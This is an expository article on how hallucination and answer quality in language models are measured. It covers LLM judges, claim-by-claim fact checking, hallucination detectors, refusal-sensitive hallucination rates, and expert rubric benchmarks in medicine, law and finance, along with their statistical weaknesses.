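The attorneys agree with the majority more often than the judge does, at 92% against 87.4%, but this comparison unfairly favors the attorneys because each attorney's own vote helps form the majority. The fairest comparison is between how often the judge agrees with individual attorneys and how often the attorneys agree with one another. The published figures put the judge's agreement between 79% and 87.5%, depending on how often it sided with the majority when the attorneys split. The attorneys agree with one another 83.4% of the time, which is within that range, so the study does not establish whether the judge's agreement is better or worse than theirs. The problem is common in this field. Nagl found that evaluations of legal graders measure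 agreement against different references and rarely report how well the human graders agree.

The benchmark counts whole answers, and GPT-5.4 matched the majority's verdict on 39 of 45 of them, for a kappa of .71. That is slightly below the attorneys' own kappa of .735, even though the comparison favours the judge.

The judge's false passes are more worrying than its kappa suggests. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of all criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%. But the attorneys had failed only 32.3% of the criteria, so the judge passed about one in six of the criteria they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another candidate judge, passed about one in eleven. Drozdov and colleagues preferred GPT-5.4 because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out, which keeps a model's average score close to the one attorneys would give. That makes sense for ranking models, but a law firm deciding whether to rely on a particular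 answer would be better off with Gemini, the stricter judge.

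## Long answers checked claim by claim

Criteria written in advance, like those in *Legal Research Bench*, can miss false claims that nobody anticipated. A grader can instead split a long answer into single claims, check each one and report the share that is supported. This method requires no reference answer or rubric, and it has become the standard way to measure hallucination in long answers.

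### The procedure and its history

A language model usually carries out most of the steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which makes sense on its own. "It treats psoriasis and can damage the liver" becomes two claims, with the drug's name in place of "it".
2. Drop whatever nobody can check, such as advice and opinions.
3. Look for evidence on each remaining claim, in a fixed source or on the web.
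4. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence either way.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number checked.

The same labels can give different hallucination rates, depending on how the grader treats claims with no evidence either way. Suppose a judge finds that seven of ten claims are supported, one is contradicted and two have no evidence for or against them. The rate is 10% if only the contradicted claim counts as a hallucination, and 30% if the two claims without evidence also count. If the grader excludes those two from the total, the rate is one in eight, or 12.5%.

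Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as FActScore, which split biographies written by language models into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended it to other subjects with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. For each claim, SAFE runs five Google searches, basing each query on the earlier results, then decides whether the results support the claim. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that someone could verify. Its developers objected that earlier scorers treated every statement as checkable.

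SAFE reads the short extracts shown in search results, not the full pages. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that a true claim can therefore look unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote, and a false one can pass when an extract is ambiguous.

The supported share is a form of precision: it measures how much of what the answer claims is right, so a single safe sentence earns full marks. Wei and colleagues therefore added a recall term:

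$$P = \frac{S}{S+N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

Here $S$ is the number of supported claims, $N$ the number of unsupported claims, and $K$ the number of supported claims a reader is assumed to want. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

### Ten claims about one drug

Suppose a patient asks about methotrexate, and a model gives this invented answer:

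> (1) Methotrexate is a common first treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. (2) It reduces inflammation in the joints. (3) Patients take it once a day. (4) It usually needs several weeks to work. (5) Doctors often prescribe folic acid alongside it. (6) Patients need regular blood tests. (7) It can damage the liver. (8) It can harm an unborn child. (9) It also treats psoriasis. (10) US regulators approved it for rheumatoid arthritis in 1988.

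Nine claims are true. The third is false, because patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and people have died after taking it daily by mistake. A second answer gives the weekly dose but puts the approval in 1978, an error that would harm nobody. The formula cannot tell the two answers apart:

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | $P$ | $F_1@10$ | $F_1@20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
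| Daily dose, right year | 9 | 1 | .90 | .90 | .60 |
| Weekly dose, wrong year | 9 | 1 | .90 | .90 | .60 |
| Daily dose, plus ten trivial truths | 19 | 1 | .95 | .97 | .95 |
| First sentence only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | .18 | .10 |

The trivial truths could be sentences such as "Folic acid is a vitamin". They raise the dangerous answer's precision and, with $K$ at 20, its combined score from .60 to .95. The recall term penalises the one-sentence answer, but it only counts supported claims and does not test whether they are the ones the patient needs. If the model left out the dose, precision would rise to 1.00.

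How finely the grader splits the answer also affects the score. If it split the first sentence into two claims, that methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis and that it is a common first treatment, 10 of 11 claims would be supported.

Weighting claims by the harm they could do would give the two answers different scores, but someone would have to set the weights, as Hazcheck's experts did for dangerous goods. A simpler option, from the legal warrant proposal, is to check only the claims that could change what the user does.

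### HalluHard and its judge

*HalluHard* applies the method to conversations in which the model has to cite its sources. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions, and a language model playing the user then asks two follow-ups. There are 250 opening questions each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions come from the Stanford study of legal research tools. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the research and medical questions from older papers and guidelines that the tested models had probably seen in training. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

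GPT-5-mini is also the judge. For each claim, it searches the web for up to five rounds, stopping once it rates the evidence sufficient, and opens a few results in full, including PDFs. A program selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. The judge then checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether its content supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

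In one example, a model gives a correct reference to a paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but says the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

The hallucination rate is the share of extracted, checkable claims that fail. The extractor keeps only claims with a citation, so an uncited falsehood does not raise the rate. In each field except programming, the judge checks five random claims per reply in 100 conversations, or at most 1,500 claims per model. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number reduces the advantage of making fewer, less informative claims. But a random sample has, on average, the same share of false claims as the whole reply, so adding trivial truths would still lower the rate. A sample of five would miss the fatal claim about methotrexate half the time, and three quarters of the time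 in the padded answer.

To validate the judge, two postgraduate students extracted and labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours:

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HalluHard*'s judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
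| SAFE, with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge did best on content, but it led SAFE by only about seven claims. Its agreement with the students is also less impressive if most of the claims were bad. On research questions, the judge found that 83.9% of the claims Claude Opus 4.5 made without web search were not supported by the source. If the ten answers were similar, a program that failed every claim without reading it would have agreed with the students about 84% of the time.

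The students' sample also contained no legal or medical claims. Neither of the judge's two checks covers whether a court has since overruled a cited case, so lawyers need to validate its legal verdicts separately.

### What web search changed

*HalluHard* reports these rates for two leading models of early 2026, with and without search, and for a small model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

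| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% |

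The average combines two kinds of rate. For programming, the judge reads the whole reply and fails it if it contains even one invented package, import or function call. The other columns are rates per claim, and they would look much worse per answer. The ten validation answers had about 12 claims each. If 30% of claims fail and the failures are independent, the chance that such an answer contains none is

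$$.70^{12} \approx .014$$

In practice errors cluster, so more answers would be free of unsupported claims than if errors were independent. But at a rate of 30% per claim, most answers of this length still contain at least one unsupported claim.

Search helped most in research and medicine. In law it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate by about 12 points, while GPT-5.2's rose by two points, which may be chance. Search mainly reduced faulty references. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. The Stanford study found the same fault in legal research tools.

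Part of the problem is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, although the judge could. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, which Fan and colleagues consider a likely reason for the gap between the two models. A model can therefore get a lower rate by citing sources that are easier to read, even if a specialist would prefer the original paper.

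In the three fields with citations, rates tended to rise over the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared in later replies, probably because the model's input includes its earlier mistakes. In programming, rates tended to fall as users' requests became narrower.

More reasoning did not reliably help. On legal questions, 46.2% of Opus 4.5's claims were unsupported at low reasoning effort and 44.8% at high effort. But its replies at high effort contained more claims to sample, 1,454 instead of 1,184. That works out to about 651 unsupported claims instead of 547, so a lawyer would have had more errors to find.

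### Errors that no single claim contains

Checking claims one at a time can also miss faults in how they fit together. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time, and most of the rest to gaps in knowledge.

In one of the study's examples, GPT-4o had to put the events of a published hospital case in order. One physician objected that it had placed findings from a clinic visit and from the emergency department at the wrong points in the timeline. Claim checking could miss this error because the patient did have those findings. If the splitter separated "the patient had bruises on his knees" from its date, the claim would count as supported. Another physician objected that the answer left out a gastric bypass six years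 earlier, which was important for the diagnosis. Claim checking would also miss this omission.

The study counts logical inconsistencies as hallucinations, but it includes only errors that could alter clinical decisions, so the daily dose of methotrexate would count but the wrong approval year would not. The results also fit the physicians' assessment. Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. A median of 76.6% of responses from general models were free of hallucinations, compared with 51.3% for models with extra medical training.

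The exact share of reasoning errors is less certain, because physicians often disagree about how to classify an error. Seven annotators with medical training labelled answers about 20 hospital cases. On an index from 0 to 1 that measures the overlap between two people's labels, they averaged .272 for the type of hallucination and .347 for the level of risk. If the audits relied on similar judgments, another group of physicians might well have found a different percentage.

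### Detectors that followed length

Reading sources for every claim is slow, so researchers have also built detectors that look for signs of hallucination in the model itself. Some use perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability. Others use semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's replies to the same question differ in meaning. To test a detector, researchers need answers already labelled right or wrong, and many have based the labels on ROUGE scores. They commonly label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

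The rule fails on simple cases. Suppose the reference answer is "24 hours". The wrong answer "72 hours" shares one of its two words with the reference and scores .50, so it counts as correct. "The employer must report the hospital admission to OSHA within 24 hours" is right, but only two of its 12 words are in the reference:

$$\frac{2 \cdot \frac{2}{12} \cdot 1}{\frac{2}{12} + 1} \approx .29$$

ROUGE labels this sentence a hallucination because it is long.

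*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared such labels with human ones on 200 short answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. ROUGE flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, but people considered only 40.1% of the answers it flagged wrong. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, flagged the same share of the wrong answers, and 73.6% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these percentages do not describe ordinary answers.

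The study then retested the detectors using the judge's labels. The scores below are for Mistral on questions from Google searches. Each score is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score .50.

| Detector | With ROUGE labels | With the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | .852 | .584 |
| Eigenscore (consistency of internal states) | .873 | .669 |
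| eRank (complexity of internal states) | .925 | .678 |
| Semantic entropy | .836 | .729 |

The study reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but this figure is the difference divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31%. The effect also varied by model. With Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's average score over three question sets rose from .715 to .725.

Length probably explains the inflated scores. ROUGE gives long answers lower scores, so the results of a detector that mainly responds to length will match ROUGE's. Simple measures of length, such as the average number of words over repeated answers, did about as well as, and sometimes better than, semantic entropy and other complex detectors. The tests used short factual answers from two small 2024 models. Length may predict errors less well in long professional answers, but new detectors should still have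 to outperform a word count.

Detectors and metrics that check an answer against a source can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six groups of metrics, from word overlap to GPT-4 as a judge, using four datasets and 37 models. GPT-4 agreed best with human labels, with an average F1 score of .74, where chance would give .50 to .56. A classifier trained on dialogue scored .83 on one set of dialogues but .49 on another, no better than chance.

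Most of the metrics correlated weakly with one another. On two datasets, two of them agreed on more than 80% of the answers, but only because both labeled every answer a hallucination. Most answers in those datasets were hallucinations, so the two metrics also appeared to agree with better ones.

Refusals also made the automatic graders disagree. Some of Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, and they got low scores from a metric based on similarity to the source but high scores from GPT-4. Kulkarni and colleagues found this only by reading the outputs.

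### What a hallucination rate is a share of

Whether a refusal counts for or against a model depends on what the wrong answers are divided by. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses an unusual denominator in its benchmark of 6,000 short questions on business, law, health and other fields. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give models no search tools and tell them that declining to answer is better than being wrong. A model judge sorts the replies into $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted. The benchmark then reports two main figures besides accuracy:

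$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Take two invented models and 100 questions:

| | Model A, always answers | Model B, often declines |
|---|---|---|
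| Correct | 70 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 30 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 30 |
| Incorrect, as a share of all questions | 30% | 30% |
| Incorrect, as a share of answers given | 30% | 43% |
| Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate | 100% | 50% |
| Index | 40 | 10 |

Both models give 30 wrong answers, so they tie when wrong answers are divided by all questions. A is better when they are divided by answers given, and B is better on Artificial Analysis's rate. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the share of given answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis's rate is more useful to a developer who wants the model to search or pass the question to a person when it should.

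The same reversal occurs with real models. The next table combines results from the benchmark's November 2025 launch with those for Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. Where the firm gives only the accuracy and one other figure, the other figures are calculated from the formulas. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, as a share of answers given |
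|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 73% | 26% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has almost three times Haiku's hallucination rate, yet its answers are less than half as likely to be wrong. It can answer far more questions correctly, but it rarely declines to answer the ones it can't.

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%. In a compliance check where a false pass was ten times as bad as a false fail, the threshold for passing a document was 91%. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index and would have ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that every model they tested attempted at least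 42% of the questions.

A model can also get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer most questions. On the Artificial Analysis results page that includes Claude Fable 5.1, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A model of that size knows few of the answers, and it most likely declined nearly every question. The next lowest rates on the page are 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B, which are also hard to interpret without the models' accuracy figures.

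The rate can fall without a model knowing less or answering less usefully. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy.

How often a model declines to answer also depends on the questions. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models often declined when the work did not exist, but tended to guess when it was real and little known. A test that relies on invented court cases could therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be when asked about an obscure but real regulation.

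## Expert checklists in medicine, law and finance

Unlike claim checking, a task-specific rubric tests whether an answer includes what the reader needs, such as the right dose of methotrexate, because experts decide beforehand what a good answer must contain and avoid. The best-known benchmark that uses such rubrics is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

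HealthBench has 5,000 conversations in which a layperson or a clinician asks about health and the model must write the next reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some conversations are synthetic and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. A group of 262 physicians wrote the rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for content an answer should avoid.

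The judge is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. It receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. The score for the answer is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria the answer meets}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

In an invented case, a 74-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin hit his head an hour ago. He feels fine, and his daughter asks whether he can rest at home. A model's answer recommends taking him to an emergency department, explains why, lists warning signs and suggests ibuprofen for his headache.

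| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises taking him to an emergency department now | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that warfarin makes bleeding in the brain more likely | +7 | Yes |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting or confusion | +5 | Yes |
| Suggests bringing a list of his medicines and doses | +3 | No |
| Recommends ibuprofen or aspirin, which increase the risk of bleeding | −8 | Yes |
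| Treats feeling fine as proof that the injury is harmless | −6 | No |

The answer scores (10 + 7 + 5 − 8) / 25, or .56. Without the ibuprofen it would score 22/25, or .88.

Points earned on one criterion can make up for points lost on another, and HealthBench sets no minimum score for the most important criterion. An answer that never mentions the emergency department but meets the other three positive criteria scores 15/25, or .60. That is higher than the score of the answer with the ibuprofen, even though the daughter might keep her father at home.

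The score also depends on weights that another physician might have set differently. With −4 points for ibuprofen instead of −8, the same answer would score .72. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why some criteria outweigh others and for not tying them to medical guidelines.

A single answer can score below zero. For example, an answer that only reassured the daughter and recommended ibuprofen would get −14/25. HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations and reports a negative average as 0.

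### How closely the judge agrees with physicians

To test the judge, Arora and colleagues had physicians also decide whether answers met the criteria. The physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Arora and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and GPT-4.1 reached .709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and got .707.

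Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A program that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about .44. Random verdicts with the same pass rate would score about .50. The judge's macro-F1 is clearly higher than both, but far below 1.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the judge and physicians. That range probably refers to macro-F1 rather than raw agreement, because physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of the cases. Most cases had two graders. If all of them did, the physicians' kappa would be about .36 and their macro-F1 about .68, slightly below the judge's. So the judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but agreement between physicians is a low standard.

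Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or on chance. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because these factors explain only about 3% of it. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals, where a wrong verdict can matter most.

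The validation also leaves out most of what determines the score, because the physicians judged only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. In the 3,474 HealthBench questions used in *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation. These specific criteria may be easier to judge, but HealthBench's agreement figures don't show whether they are.

Later studies have tried to define when a judge is good enough. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded 159 answers without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's. The study calculated each physician's macro-F1 against the other two, with a fourth physician settling their disagreements. It accepts the judge if its macro-F1 is at or above the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval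 includes their average. The second condition makes a mediocre judge easier to accept when the sample is small, because the interval is wider.

### Length, later versions and current scores

OpenAI also reports scores on two subsets. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated, and HealthBench Hard contains difficult conversations. A chart from OpenAI gives these results for its models of 2025 and earlier:

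| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

The models' scores barely differ on the Consensus subset. GPT-4o's 0.0 on the Hard subset probably means its average was negative, in which case the published score doesn't show how bad the answers were.

In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor for clinicians, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), which covers consultations about care, medical writing and research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric. OpenAI chose the examples partly because its own models did poorly on them, which makes comparisons with other companies' models less fair.

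HealthBench Professional also penalizes length, in response to the common criticism that rubrics reward long answers. Without a penalty, each additional sentence may gain points by meeting a positive criterion and loses points only if it meets a negative one. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of slides reviewing the benchmark, the new score loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 4,000 characters loses about 5.9 points. The penalty discourages padding, but it applies equally to long explanations that are necessary.

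Adjusting for length can change a comparison noticeably. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists two OpenAI models from June 2026 on HealthBench Hard:

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,199 characters | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,923 characters | 31.4 | 32.0 |

The adjustment cuts Terra's lead from 2.9 points to 0.7. Both raw scores are well below the 46.2 that the older GPT-5 thinking scored. The site doesn't record which judge graded the newer models, so the drop could come from a change in scoring.

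LLM Reference lists a HealthBench Professional score of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and warns that OpenAI's scores are not comparable with Anthropic's. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

### A judge trained on physicians' decisions

*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark from Alibaba, tests whether training can bring a judge closer to physicians. It has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 decisions in which physicians had marked a criterion as met or not met. They then tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other models. Two separate groups of physicians had graded all of these answers:

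| Judge | Macro-F1 with group 1 | Macro-F1 with group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | .844 | .808 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | .782 | .771 |
| GPT-5.1 | .779 | .738 |

The two groups' agreement with each other averaged .772, which was lower than the trained judge's agreement with either group. This can happen if the judge learned what the groups have in common without copying their random errors.

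The physicians graded 23 models on the same 250 cases. Zheng and colleagues trained the judge on the grades for 12 of those models and tested it on the grades for the other 11. The judge's training data therefore probably included the test cases and their criteria, with different answers. The judge may have learned how these physicians interpret particular criteria, which would help less on a new question. Holding out whole cases would be a stricter test.

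GPT-5.1 agreed less well mainly because it is strict. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Zheng and colleagues still use it for their main results, partly because it was not trained on the benchmark's labels. When the judge was changed, GPT-5.2 still ranked first, but one of the top three models changed.

Physicians often disagreed about whether general advice satisfied a specific criterion. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and high blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview but left some required details implicit, such as the thresholds for seeking emergency care. The two groups' macro-F1 was only .253 on this answer, compared with .921 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case. A rubric can reduce such disagreement by stating whether an answer must name the threshold or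 only recommend medical help.

**A minimum score.** *ClinConsensus* also tries to prevent an answer from collecting credit for scattered minor points. An answer that meets $s$ of the 30 criteria receives

$$\frac{\max(0,\; s-9)}{21}$$

so nine criteria earn nothing, ten earn 4.8% and 15 earn 28.6%. Under this rule, the best model's score falls from 52.1% to 32.9%. But the 11 models finish in exactly the same order as they do on the plain share of criteria met. The minimum also counts criteria without regard to their importance. In a case like the head injury, an answer could reach ten criteria without sending the patient to hospital.

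The minimum of ten comes from physicians' own answers. When physicians answered 285 of the cases, a second group found that their answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. Physicians had found that the models' answers to 250 cases met more than half of the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians who wrote answers unaided also scored lowest when HealthBench launched.

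These results could mean that models give more complete advice than physicians, or that the rubrics reward writing everything down, including points a physician would leave out or raise in a follow-up question. A score above the physicians' therefore shows that a model covers more of the listed points, but is weaker evidence that patients would fare better.

### Law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied the HealthBench method to law and finance. The 182 recruited professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The professional who wrote each criterion assigned it one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level's range. Each criterion had to test one thing and contain all the information a grader needs. A negative criterion might deduct points for discussing a section of the tax code irrelevant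 to the question.

HealthBench's formula divides by the sum of positive points, so it fails when a rubric category has only negative criteria. For results by category, Akyürek and colleagues therefore rescale the score so that the worst possible total is 0 and the best is 1. The answer with the ibuprofen would score (14 + 14) / (25 + 14), or .72, instead of .56. An empty answer would score 14/39, or .36, instead of 0, so figures on the two scales are not comparable.

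To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models grade answers to 101 tasks:

| Grader | Average kappa | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with each expert | .605 | .802 |
| o4-mini, with each expert | .603 | .801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with each expert | .535 | .765 |
| One expert with the other | .589 | .813 |

This comparison measures the judges and the experts against the same standard, a single expert, which the comparison in *Legal Research Bench* does not do. o4-mini scores slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, so it seems to agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1.

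All four macro-F1 figures are higher than HealthBench's .709. One likely reason is that these criteria are specific to the task, while HealthBench's validation used general ones. The difference in subject may also contribute.

The best models scored .51 in finance and .50 in law. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote nearly twice as much as the leaders but scored lower.

### False statements that no criterion covers

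Suppose the model drops the ibuprofen from its answer about the head injury but adds, "Once a scan is normal, no bleeding can develop later." This is false, and it could lead the daughter to ignore new symptoms that night. The answer still scores .88, because the judge checks only the six listed criteria and none concerns later bleeding.

A typical HealthBench rubric has 11 criteria, too few to cover every possible error. Nagl also warns that rubrics can miss fundamental errors in legal answers.

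A general criterion such as "contains no false medical statements" would cover more errors, but the judge would have to recognise them from its own knowledge, as a judge without a reference answer does. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, such judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. A general criterion can also carry little weight. *ClinConsensus* used general criteria to guide its rubrics, including one against invented drugs and research. Where a case's rubric includes that criterion, it is one of 30 with equal weight, so an invented drug would lower the share of criteria met by about three percentage points.

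Reviewing the rubric may not reveal a missing criterion either. In *PRBench*, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which suggests that most of them are valid, but judging each listed criterion does not test whether an important one is missing.

Claim checking could detect errors that the rubric misses, such as the false sentence about the scan. The rubric would still detect missing warning signs, so an evaluation needs both methods when someone will act on the advice.

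### Rubrics against pairwise comparison

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against rubrics. The researchers took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private set of tasks typical of large law firms, such as advising a client on an indemnification clause. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels by instructing it to make its analysis, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgment and nuance "excellent", "good" or "intermediate".

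Then 51 lawyers graded the answers. For some tasks they scored each answer with the rubric that legal experts had written for BigLaw Bench, and for others they chose the better of two answers. Yang and colleagues tested how well each method recovered the intended order:

| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | .908 | .150 |
| Individual comparisons in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
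| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single grader, because they combine many lawyers' judgments on each task. There were about 17 judgments for each pair of levels. If each judgment is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time. Pairwise comparison is still better, but a single lawyer comparing two answers chose the intended one only about two times in three.

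Eight model judges also recovered the correct order better when they compared answers in pairs than when they used the rubrics. GPT-5.4 got 59.9% of pairs right in direct comparison and 42.7% with the rubrics, while Claude Opus 4.8 got 89.0% and 46.5%. Some judges therefore ranked answers in the wrong order more often than not when they used a rubric.

A program that always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended ranking 99.3% of the time, more often than any lawyer or model. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length with 300 new comparisons, in which they left the "excellent" answer unchanged and generated a longer version of the weaker one. Lawyers then chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

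They then estimated how much of the preference went with length. Let $L$ be the advantage of being longer and $Q$ the advantage from everything else:

$$.703 = .5 + Q + L \qquad .437 = .5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L$ = .133 and $Q$ = .070, so about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. At equal length, lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. The comparison is rough because length may also affect rubric scores and the 95% interval for $Q$ runs from .007 to .132. The extra text may also contain useful analysis, so $L$ may not be entirely bias.

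The three levels of answer came from prompting, with limited checks that their intended order was right. An experienced attorney reviewed the method, and GPT-5.4 chose "excellent" over "good" answers 69 times out of 100. The rubrics mostly test completeness, but the prompts also changed qualities such as nuance and willingness to take a position. An "intermediate" answer that contains every required point should therefore get the same rubric score as a more elaborate one. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

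On average, GPT-5.4 awarded the excellent answers more positive points than the intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9). These rubrics deduct points for faults such as hallucinations and irrelevant material, and longer answers have more room for both. If the deductions were deserved, some "excellent" answers were worse in that respect. Ignoring the deductions made GPT-5.4's rubric scores match the intended order much better, but made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

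The rubrics may also be flawed. Other legal experts had reviewed them, but Yang and colleagues cite no earlier test of whether the rubrics give better answers higher scores, and they accept that different rubrics might do better. The study therefore shows that these rubrics were poor at detecting this kind of difference between answers from one model, but not that rubrics in general measure legal quality poorly.

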